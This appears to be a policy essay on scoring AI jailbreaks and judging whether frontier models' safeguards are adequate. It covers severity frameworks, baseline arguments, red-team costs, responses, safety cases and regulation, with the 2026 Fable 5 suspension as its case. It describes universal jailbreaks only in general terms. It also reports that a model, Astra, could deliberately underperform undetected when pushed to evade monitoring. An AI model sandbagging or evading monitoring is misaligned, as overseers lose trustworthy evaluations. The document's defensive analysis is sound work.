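In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. OpenAI had said in September that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system. The Forum advises against relying on the framework until its comment period ends on 21 December, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, so it is too early to speak of adoption.

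The framework has almost the same four axes as Anthropic's draft, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope determine a severity score, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery determine a likelihood score. Tom's Hardware describes capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. If that means a jailbreak with a small capability gain can't get a high rating by being well known and easy to use, the framework removes the jump in Anthropic's draft. To get the top score for scope, a jailbreak must work without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as discovering vulnerabilities and writing malware.

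The Forum also scores discovery differently, giving a jailbreak 0 if finding it takes a lot of money, specialised infrastructure or the kind of privileged access developers give to trusted testers. The hypothetical government tester's jailbreak would score 0 only if the few hours of work had depended on such access.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a rival score that treats other models in nearly the opposite way. It is out of 10, with 25% based on the share of vendors a jailbreak affects, 15% on the share of models, 30% on how many forbidden subjects it works on, and 30% on the quality of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models scores 6.95. If it affected only one model from one vendor, it would score 5.05.

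Under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, a jailbreak's success on other models tends to lower its score, because it suggests that attackers could get the same help elsewhere. 0DIN's rule suits a security team that uses models from several vendors and wants to know how many of them a technique affects. Anthropic's suits a developer deciding how urgently to fix one model, who needs to know what an attacker gains from that model in particular.

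### The baseline argument

The rule about zero capability gain follows from the purpose of safeguards, which is to prevent harm. The harm a jailbreak does is the difference between what attackers can do with it and what they could do without it. An attacker who can't get past Fable 5's safeguards will usually turn to the next best tool. If that tool does the same job for about the same money, time and skill, blocking the jailbreak will prevent very little harm.

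Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a logging component in a great many Java programs. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding it then, the attacker would have had a way into servers all over the world that nobody knew how to defend, and the jailbreak would rate as severe. If someone did the same with a model today, the jailbreak would rate CJS-0 even though the model's behaviour is the same, because the baseline has changed now that the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it.

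Log4Shell is an easy case because anyone can find it cheaply and reliably with a scanner. More often, the alternative is somewhat worse than the jailbroken model, and the grader has to compare costs. Suppose a weaker model finds a flaw on 2% of tries at $1 each, and the jailbroken model finds it on 40% of tries at $5 each. Finding the flaw costs the attacker an average of $50 with the weaker model and $12.50 with the jailbroken one, a real but small gain. If the weaker model never finds the flaw, the gain is large because no amount of spending makes up the difference.

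The argument holds only if the alternative is available to the same attackers, does the same task and costs about as much once failed tries are included. The companies have not agreed on how to choose this alternative. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) called the choice of baseline "an open question".

### Objections to the baseline argument

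**The baseline rises as open models improve.** In autumn 2026 Anthropic tested how well GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from Zhipu, could write exploits for the Chrome browser. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 runs, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Mythos. On a second test GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%, while two other popular open models scored 0%. A jailbreak that unlocked Mythos-level exploit writing in Fable 5 would have given attackers a very large gain in June and a much smaller one by October, even if neither Fable nor the jailbreak had changed.

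Developers can also use one another as excuses. Suppose only models A and B will give a certain kind of help. A's developer can truthfully say that blocking it would achieve nothing, because attackers would move to B, and B's developer can say the same about A. The help stays available even though the two companies could block it by acting together.

The best reply is to count only help that nobody can withdraw toward the baseline. People who have downloaded an open model can keep it, but a company can change what its hosted model refuses at any time. This rule excludes most of Anthropic's evidence about the Fable 5 technique, because five of the eight models that matched Fable were Anthropic's own hosted models and two were OpenAI's. The eighth, Kimi K2.7, is open, and it is enough to support the conclusion for the tasks in Amazon's report. A rising baseline is still bad, but it results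 from releasing capable models without lasting safeguards, and giving later jailbreaks a higher grade would not undo that.

**The other model may need a jailbreak too.** If so, the grader should add the attacker's cost of finding or buying one. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI's own search found a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the search had found none after more than $14,200.

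A Grok jailbroken for $58 belongs in the baseline for practical purposes, although a criminal without FAR.AI's toolkit would pay more. GPT-5.6 Sol's ability alone doesn't put it in the baseline, because an attacker would have to get past strong safeguards to use it. The UK institute's success against Sol shows that $14,200 isn't the limit for every method, but few attackers have the institute's skills or access. Safeguards matter little to the baseline in the Amazon case, because Anthropic found that the other models needed no jailbreak.

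If grading a jailbreak takes into account other models that are easily jailbroken, the least careful developer lowers the grades of jailbreaks in everyone else's models. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest capable models that attackers can reach. That describes the risk fairly, and a grade should reflect it. But it is a poor reason for more careful developers to relax, because their safeguards will limit what attackers can do as soon as the weaker developer improves.

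**Developers grade their own cases.** A developer that wants a low grade only has to justify a zero for capability gain, because that zero ends the scoring. The floor rule doesn't prevent this, since it applies only after someone has scored that axis. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a similar problem with jailbreak reports, where developers dispute the severity and set their own deadlines for a fix. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a scale owned by the companies it covers will have trouble winning trust, and suggests that a neutral body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards, should run it. OWASP is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and the newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of that project.

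Software companies often score their own vulnerabilities too, and self-grading can be acceptable if others can check the result. A developer that scores capability gain at zero should publish which models it used for comparison, how many tries each needed and how much help each received. Anthropic published only the first of these for the Fable 5 technique. If the details are too dangerous to publish, the person who reported the jailbreak or a government institute could score it independently, and the developer could publish both scores.

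Small gains from a jailbreak add up across many attempts. The 2026 break-in campaigns did most of their harm by using familiar methods at scale. Suppose a jailbreak raises the success rate of a phishing message from 1% to 1.2%. One attacker would hardly notice, but across 500,000 messages the increase means 1,000 more victims.

Even a jailbreak that saves each attacker only a few hours should score above zero because, as Mitchell explains the draft, a technique can count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or money that a harmful task requires. Its breadth and discoverability then count too. The four axes still don't account for how many people are using the technique, so a grader who sees heavy use should use their discretion to raise the level. When the gain per attacker is zero, a large number of attackers doesn't change the result, because all of them could have used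 the alternative.

Despite these objections, the baseline argument is still a valid way to grade a single jailbreak, but it does not show that the developer's safeguards work. In June, Fable 5's safeguards failed to stop something they were meant to stop, and that would be worth knowing even if every other model had given the same help.

### Comparison with software flaws

Anthropic drew on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Vendors, security teams and regulators have used CVSS as a shared vocabulary for nearly two decades. According to Resilient Cyber, US government agencies and many companies used the scores to decide which flaws to fix first, although a CVSS base score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or can reach the affected machine. In one study, choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone did no better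 than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based deadlines with a decision procedure that takes these facts into account.

CVSS users can consult a separate score, EPSS, which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Anthropic's draft has no equivalent, since discoverability concerns whether attackers *could* get the technique, not whether they are using it. But an AI company can check for actual use more easily than most software vendors can. Its model runs on its own servers, so it can search past conversations for the technique, as far back as it keeps them.

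Jailbreaks differ from software vulnerabilities most clearly in how they can be fixed. Log4Shell got the maximum CVSS score of 10, and Rapid7, a security company, records that Apache, which maintains Log4j, released a version with a fix. Programmers could find and change the faulty code, but a jailbreak rarely has a faulty line to correct. The developer can train a classifier on the technique, but the model keeps the harmful ability, other wordings may still elicit it, and the classifier will block some harmless requests.

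Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of safeguards can stop every possible harmful prompt. Resilient Cyber reasonably concludes that jailbreaks will always be possible. But the proof doesn't show how hard it is to find the remaining jailbreaks, so developers can still make that slow and expensive.

Jailbreaks are easier to deal with than software vulnerabilities in one respect. An AI company can put a new classifier in front of every user of its hosted model at once, while a software patch protects only those who install it, and some organisations take years to do so.

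A jailbreak's CJS level can also change over time, even when the flaw's CVSS score doesn't. Log4Shell's CVSS score is still 10, but a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell today is CJS-0. Both scores are right because CVSS rates what the flaw does to a server that has it, while CJS rates what an attacker gains from a model that points it out. A CJS level should therefore be recorded with a date, and the developer should grade an unresolved jailbreak again whenever a strong open model appears or the technique leaks.

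Resilient Cyber also criticises the draft for leaving out where the model is running, since jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is a much smaller problem than jailbreaking an agent that controls a company's servers. Microsoft similarly advises judging a jailbreak by consequences such as unauthorised access, as Kumari reports in *Explained*. Businesses that build models into their own products should grade jailbreaks this way. This approach helps less with the misuse that Anthropic's scale covers, because there the attackers choose which tools to connect.

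### Possible responses

A grade helps a developer decide how urgently to act, but the best response also depends on what the jailbreak exploits, who knows about it and whether anyone is using it.

A new classifier suits a technique with a recognisable pattern and a real capability gain. The developer can often build it within days or weeks, and it takes effect for everyone. It also hinders people whose harmless requests resemble the attack, so it is a poor response to a CJS-0 jailbreak unless the developer suspects that the technique could do more than the report showed.

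Handing blocked requests to a weaker model makes false positives less harmful, because the user still gets an answer, but it can lower performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so the gap between their benchmark scores shows how much the safeguards reduce performance. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer-blogger paddo (2026) puts the loss at 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, even though the tasks involved no cyber work. paddo also notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the weaker model, so the attackers got some help but did not reach the stronger model's abilities. By the baseline argument, a developer can accept this if the weaker model offers only what is freely available elsewhere, and it should check that before choosing the fallback.

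Acting against an account targets the person using a jailbreak but doesn't block the technique. It works best when the jailbreak looks like ordinary work and a classifier would block too many honest users, or when a few accounts are responsible for most of the misuse. OpenAI takes a milder approach by applying stricter refusals to higher-risk accounts. Besides the problem of stolen accounts, a developer that bans researchers testing in good faith will receive fewer reports.

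If a technique might work on other companies' models, the developer should tell them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and the Forum's *Publications* include a February 2026 update on sharing threats and vulnerabilities. The developer should contact companies outside the Forum separately. Each person who learns the technique could leak it, so the warning should go to a small security team. Warning others also answers part of the objection about A and B, because it lets both companies fix the weakness at about the same time.

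Bounties and confidential reporting bring jailbreaks to the developer before criminals find them, and under Anthropic's draft, confidentiality lowers the discoverability score. But outsiders then can't check whether the developer has understated the problem or left it unfixed. Researchers who report software flaws usually handle this by publishing after a deadline, often 90 days. That is riskier for a jailbreak because there may be no complete fix by then. A reasonable compromise is to publish the kind of technique, the tasks it unlocked, the grade and the date of the fix, but keep the working prompts private.

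Suspending the model is the only response that stops every variation of a jailbreak immediately. It makes sense when the capability gain is large, attackers have the technique or could easily get it, and no other measure will work in time. But it also takes the model away from defenders and leaves attackers with the alternatives they already have. The Fable 5 suspension met few of these conditions on the public evidence, and CNAS (2026), an American think tank, described the severity of the jailbreak as still contested two weeks after the government's order. That uncertainty is a reason to consider narrower restrictions first. OpenAI, for example, planned to give a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities before extending access to verified defenders. Delaying a release, as OpenAI also did with Astra, is less disruptive than withdrawing a model that people already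 depend on.

For the hypothetical universal jailbreak, the developer has some time because only the tester knows the technique, but perhaps not much, because finding it took only hours. The developer should first search its records for signs that someone else is using the technique, then build a classifier and test it on many variations, and warn other developers if the technique seems likely to transfer to their models. If the records show attackers using it, or if it leaks before the classifier is ready, the developer should restrict the model's cyber abilities to verified users. It should suspend the whole model only if it can't separate those abilities from the rest.

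## Deciding whether the safeguards are adequate

The decision to release or withdraw a model depends on all its safeguards, including how well they would work against jailbreaks nobody has found yet, so it can differ from what the severity grade of a single jailbreak would suggest. The technique Amazon reported would probably rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's draft scale, but it led to a suspension of nearly three weeks. The UK AI Security Institute found much more serious universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released both models.

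Whether that makes sense depends on which standard the safeguards have to meet. At least four are possible, and people in the Fable 5 dispute often argued from one without saying which.

### Four standards

The strictest standard is that nobody knows of a working jailbreak. Officials can apply it quickly because they don't have to debate severity, and developers can't argue their way out of it. It makes most sense where a single answer, such as a complete recipe for a biological weapon, could do enormous harm. A jailbreak found within days of release also suggests there are others, which seems to be roughly how US officials reasoned in June.

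Probably no leading model would meet the government's standard. Anthropic and OpenAI both think that no model is likely to be free of jailbreaks. In a statement on 12 June, covered in ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*, Anthropic objected that applying the standard across the industry would halt all new frontier releases. The standard also favours developers who don't look for jailbreaks, because a company with no bounty programme and no outside testers will know of fewer than one that spends months searching.

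A second standard is that testers find no universal jailbreak after a stated amount of effort. A regulator might require that three experts who can see the classifiers' verdicts work for 200 hours without finding one. Anyone with the same access can repeat the test on another model, and the regulator can raise the number of hours as models become more capable. The test also focuses on the jailbreaks that make long attacks practical. But the result depends heavily on who does the testing, and a model could pass despite a narrow jailbreak that lets an attacker find one critical flaw in widely used software. The test also doesn't measure how quickly the developer would respond once somebody found and shared a jailbreak.

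A third possibility is to require that a jailbroken model gives attackers nothing beyond what widely available models already give. This ties the safeguards to harm they can prevent and spares defenders some pointless refusals. The objections to the baseline argument apply here too, chiefly that the baseline keeps rising. The standard is also much harder to meet for a whole system than for a single finding. Grading Amazon's technique only required knowing what it added on the tasks in the report, but clearing Fable 5 as a whole would require finding out what the best available technique adds on the hardest tasks.

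The last standard, and the closest to what we care about, is low remaining risk after counting every safeguard, including monitoring, bans, identity checks and the speed of repairs. A developer whose classifier misses 5% of harmful requests but who notices and bans attackers within an hour may run a safer service than one whose classifier misses 1% and who never checks the logs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes this view of AI risk in general. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that nobody can reduce risks to "precisely zero" but that the right choices can make them very small. thezvi grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate" for a company racing towards superintelligence.

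The weakness of this standard is that nobody can observe the remaining risk directly, so the developer has to estimate it, mostly from data that outsiders never see.

### Four models against the four standards

The entries below reflect the public evidence at each model's release or, for Fable 5, at its return on 1 July.

| Standard | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
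| No known jailbreak | Not met | Not met | Not met | Met only if repaired ones don't count |
| No universal jailbreak within a stated effort | Met for 1,000 bounty hours, unsettled for experts | Not met | Not met | No qualifying jailbreak, but no hours stated |
| Nothing beyond widely available models | Met on Amazon's tasks, untested on harder ones | Probably not met | Probably not met | Depends on whether a serious jailbreak remains |
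| Low remaining risk | Anthropic says yes; officials restricted it, then approved it | OpenAI says yes | OpenAI says yes | OpenAI says yes |

In the first row, Fable 5 fails even after its repair, because the new classifier still occasionally misses Amazon's technique. GPT-5.5 fails because the UK institute could not confirm the repair, and GPT-5.6 fails because the institute expected to find more jailbreaks like those it had reported. Astra passes only if we ignore the jailbreaks that OpenAI found and blocked before release.

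Fable 5 does clearly better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in the second row, though its entry is uncertain because the UK institute made early progress against it. Astra's result is good but incomplete, because the criterion includes "within a stated effort" and OpenAI did not publish how much effort its private testers made.

The third row took the most judgement. In April the UK institute measured GPT-5.5's abilities using a version that refuses less. OpenAI reports that the model solved 90.5% of expert-level security tasks when given five attempts at each, against 71.4% for GPT-5.4. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, which GPT-5.4 had never done. The samples were small and the margins of error overlap, but someone who jailbroke GPT-5.5 in April would probably have had more help than they could get from the previous generation. Two months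 later, Anthropic cited GPT-5.5 as an example of what is widely available.

GPT-5.6 was more capable again, and the institute's jailbreaks appeared to leave its abilities intact. Astra is more capable still. The security lab Irregular gave it 226 challenges that involve finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, and OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak that kept those abilities would give an attacker far more than the baseline. The safeguards withhold a great deal from people who don't use a jailbreak. Astra completed 2.4% of a set of requests for proof-of-concept exploits with ordinary access, and 92% with the Daybreak Blue tier for verified defenders. The second row doesn't settle how much the safeguards withhold from people who do use one.

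The last row consists entirely of conclusions, because neither company has published an estimate of the remaining risk.

### Why Fable 5 and not the GPT models

OpenAI disclosed the six-hour universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 on 23 April, in the document that announced the model's release. The US government imposed no public restriction, but on 12 June it restricted Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow and non-universal. On 9 July, eight days after Fable 5 came back, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public and reported that the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. The government again issued no order.

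As in the dispute over Anthropic's replication, the official explanation is that the other models were less capable than Mythos. OpenAI's tests give this some support. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak unlocked a great deal, but OpenAI had evidence that the model was not capable of the worst outcomes. OpenAI had run it for days at a time against well-protected software, including browsers, and it never produced a complete working attack. It found plenty of leads but judged poorly which ones were worth developing. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 could not carry out a full attack on a hardened target by itself. Amazon's technique unlocked very little, but it was used on a more capable model.

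No one has published evidence showing which combination is worse. The official explanation also doesn't fit well with the end of the suspension. Fable 5 was as capable on 1 July as on 12 June, and the main publicly known change was a classifier for one technique. That classifier should not have been enough to end the suspension if the problem was capability, and if the problem was the safeguards, the GPT models' safeguards had failed more seriously. In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but he gave no criteria for approval.

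Techzine criticized the response as outsized and ad hoc, though it acknowledged knowing little about the jailbreak. Its June article, *US blocks Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, had pointed out that attackers can get past any model's safeguards, and suggested that a long-running feud between Anthropic and the Pentagon may have drawn extra scrutiny to these two models. The evidence for that motive is circumstantial. Officials had other worries about Anthropic, including who was getting access to Mythos, and those would explain the scrutiny even if the feud played no part. Bove (2026) calls the settlement a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

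Techzine also wondered what the government would do when another company reached the same level. OpenAI's release of Astra on 3 September tested this. By OpenAI's own assessment, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so officials could hardly dismiss it as they had dismissed GPT-5.5. No public order like June's followed. Astra had better jailbreak results than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had delayed and staged its release. Those are sensible reasons to leave it on sale, but they concern safeguards, whereas officials had based their argument in June on capability.

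The jailbreak evidence alone does not justify treating Fable 5 more harshly than the GPT models. Differences in capability justify some of the harsher treatment, but not the lack of a stated rule. The June order may still have changed how companies other than Anthropic behave. OpenAI chose a staggered release for GPT-5.6, according to Techzine, which thinks the Fable case had spooked the company.

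### How OpenAI argues that its safeguards are enough

OpenAI decides these questions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for models that could contribute to severe harm. The relevant capability levels are High and Critical. OpenAI rates GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 High in cybersecurity, and Astra is the first model it has rated Critical. For each model, staff write an internal report on the safeguards, a Safety Advisory Group reviews it, and the company decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI publishes only a summary, partly because the full report would help attackers.

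OpenAI's argument for GPT-5.6 starts from three disasters it wants to prevent: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading exploit that moves through widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar break-in at international banks. OpenAI reasons that criminals and mid-sized states lack the skills, people, equipment and money for such operations, and that GPT-5.6 does not necessarily remove those obstacles. The safeguards add further difficulty at many points in a long attack. OpenAI also argues that wide access helps defenders more than attackers for now, because its models are better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking well-protected targets.

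This explains how OpenAI could report universal jailbreaks and still call the safeguards sufficient, because it wasn't relying on the safeguards alone. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes arguments from inability, that the model can't do the dangerous thing, from arguments from control, that it can but the safeguards prevent misuse. OpenAI made both kinds of argument for GPT-5.6. Even if the safeguards failed, the model still could not attack a hardened target on its own.

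Astra removes most of that second line of defence. OpenAI rated it Critical because it can do what GPT-5.6 could not, so the argument now rests almost entirely on control. OpenAI responded by assessing whole campaigns instead of single requests, since an attacker can spread harmless-looking steps over several accounts and products. Campaigns are the right unit to assess, given how the real attackers described earlier worked. But OpenAI's public documents give no number for "sufficiently minimize", so a reader can't work out how many successful attacks a year would be too many, or what test result would have led the advisory group to say no.

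### A worked safety case

A more explicit method is to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The idea comes from fields such as defence engineering. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating misuse safeguards that developers can follow to build such a case. A developer first states which attackers and which harm the safeguards must deal with, then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence on how well they work, including after release, and finally explains why the evidence is enough. Because the developer sets its requirement before testing, it can't quietly adjust it to fit the results.

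Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at the institute, apply these steps to an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They assume an attacker with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer has refusal training, classifiers, identity checks, account bans and a jailbreak bounty, and it updates its defences every day. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what such an attacker might pay.

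Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers realistic routes to the harm. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how much time each tester spends and how many requests succeed. The developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty, because actual bans would interrupt their work and make the results erratic. A separate team works out the penalty by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks. If a tester spends 40 hours, would have lost ten accounts, and each replacement takes five hours, the jailbreak counts as 90 hours of work.

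The developer then estimates how that delay affects the number of attacks. In a simplified example with invented figures, an attack takes a novice 12 months without AI and three months with an unprotected model. Each year, four people are willing to spend 12 months on an attack, and 100 are willing to spend three. If safeguards raise the time from three months to nine, and ten people are willing to spend that long, there are ten attacks a year. That is six more than without AI, while an unprotected model would lead to 96 more. The developer compares those six extra attacks with the limit it set beforehand.

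The paper uses curves and probabilities instead of this example's single figures, but the logic and the danger are the same. If somebody starts selling a working jailbreak, the six months may shrink to a few days and the number of attacks may climb back towards 100. The developer therefore keeps its red team working after release and must act before its estimate crosses the limit.

The whole argument is a chain of claims, here in simpler words than the paper's:

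- C0: The model does not raise the risk of a certain kind of harm above the limit.
  - C1: The only way it could do so is by helping novices along one known route.
  - C2: With the safeguards in place and the procedures followed, the risk along that route stays below the limit.
    - C2.1: The developer can bring the risk back down within a month of seeing it rise.
    - C2.2: The tests err towards overstating the risk for the coming month.
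    - C2.3: The resulting estimate is below the limit.
  - C3: The safeguards stay in place and keep working for as long as the model is on offer.

C0 depends on all the other claims. C2.2 in turn depends on several smaller claims, including that the testers are more skilled than the attackers and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

For a cyber model like Fable 5 or Astra, C1 is the weakest part of the case. The attackers in the public record include Russian and Chinese state groups and experienced criminals, who are not novices and have far more than $30,000. A developer could rewrite the case to assume professional attackers, but would then have to support the claim that the testers are better than those attackers, which is easy when the attacker is a novice but very hard when it is an intelligence service. Results vary a lot even among professional testers, as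 the gap between the private firms and the UK institute on GPT-5.6 showed.

The one-month period also suits some harms better than others. Clymer and colleagues call it an arbitrary stand-in for the time repairs take. Someone trying to make a biological weapon may need many months, so a jailbreak that works for four weeks gives limited help. Cyberattacks can succeed within hours, so a developer would have to detect and fix a serious jailbreak within hours or days. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock response programme for new jailbreaks. Anthropic has promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock and to take first measures immediately against the most severe class of jailbreaks. Neither company has published how long its repairs take.

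Two other links are weaker than they look. On C3, a new version of a model can lose resistance, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, so a safety case covers only the version it was written for. A developer also can no longer assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in deployment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI mostly saw such evasion when it told the model to evade, and found Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor, so this is a reason for more checks and not evidence that Astra faked its jailbreak results.

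Despite these problems, a safety case is better than a bare conclusion because critics can point to the claim they reject. If Anthropic had published one for Fable 5 in June, the dispute could have been about whether Amazon's technique changed the estimate of the remaining risk. Outsiders judging a model without a safety case should look first at the second standard, since hours of expert testing are the best evidence developers now publish. They should then find out how quickly the developer detects and repairs a jailbreak, and what the model could do for an attacker if the safeguards failed.

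### What the rules require

No rule in the United States sets a pass mark for jailbreak resistance. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a clearinghouse through which agencies handle software vulnerabilities, but it does not require developers to have their models tested. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June, two days before the Fable 5 directive, that Amodei wanted the order to require testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Without a testing law, officials turned to export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreign users and include no test of whether a model's safeguards work.

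As part of the settlement over Fable 5, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to submit new safeguards for independent testing. These commitments are voluntary and apply only to Anthropic, which wants Congress to turn them into rules that apply equally to every frontier developer.

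State laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act adds a 72-hour reporting deadline from January 2027. A developer can meet these requirements with a standard it wrote itself.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter comes closest to the approach of Clymer and colleagues. Signatories commit to defining in advance which systemic risks they will accept, and to using safeguards that can withstand pressure such as jailbreaking. Each company still chooses its own criteria, so the code could make an argument like OpenAI's more explicit without making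 it stricter.

Giving a government the power to block models would close this gap but create another problem. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan source, reproduces at length a criticism by Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. The Fable 5 case gives this objection some force, because officials used a broad power within about a day and have never published the tests behind their decision. A published standard would limit officials as well as developers.

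### Anthropic's pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic would hold back general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. The Polish news report *Anthropic wstrzymuje premiery nowych modeli AI*, from TVN24, adds that he admitted the hold had caused costly delays. Anthropic separately delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted that delay.

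Here a developer seems to be applying the fourth standard to itself. Earlier the same month, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and said its safeguards were as robust as before. A few weeks later, it judged that its misuse detection was not good enough for future models. These judgments can both be right, because the same rate of missed misuse does more damage as models become more capable.

The announcement is also more credible than a published framework would be, because Anthropic gives up more by making it. Its rivals have not stopped. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker, and Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

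The published accounts do not give the condition for ending the pause. "Better at flagging misuse" could mean catching 90% of attackers within a day or 50% within a month. If Anthropic releases its next model in the spring, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it did so because the filters had improved enough or because competition had become too strong. Anthropic could make this clear by announcing beforehand who the outside testers are, how many hours and what access they will get, and how quickly it must detect misuse.
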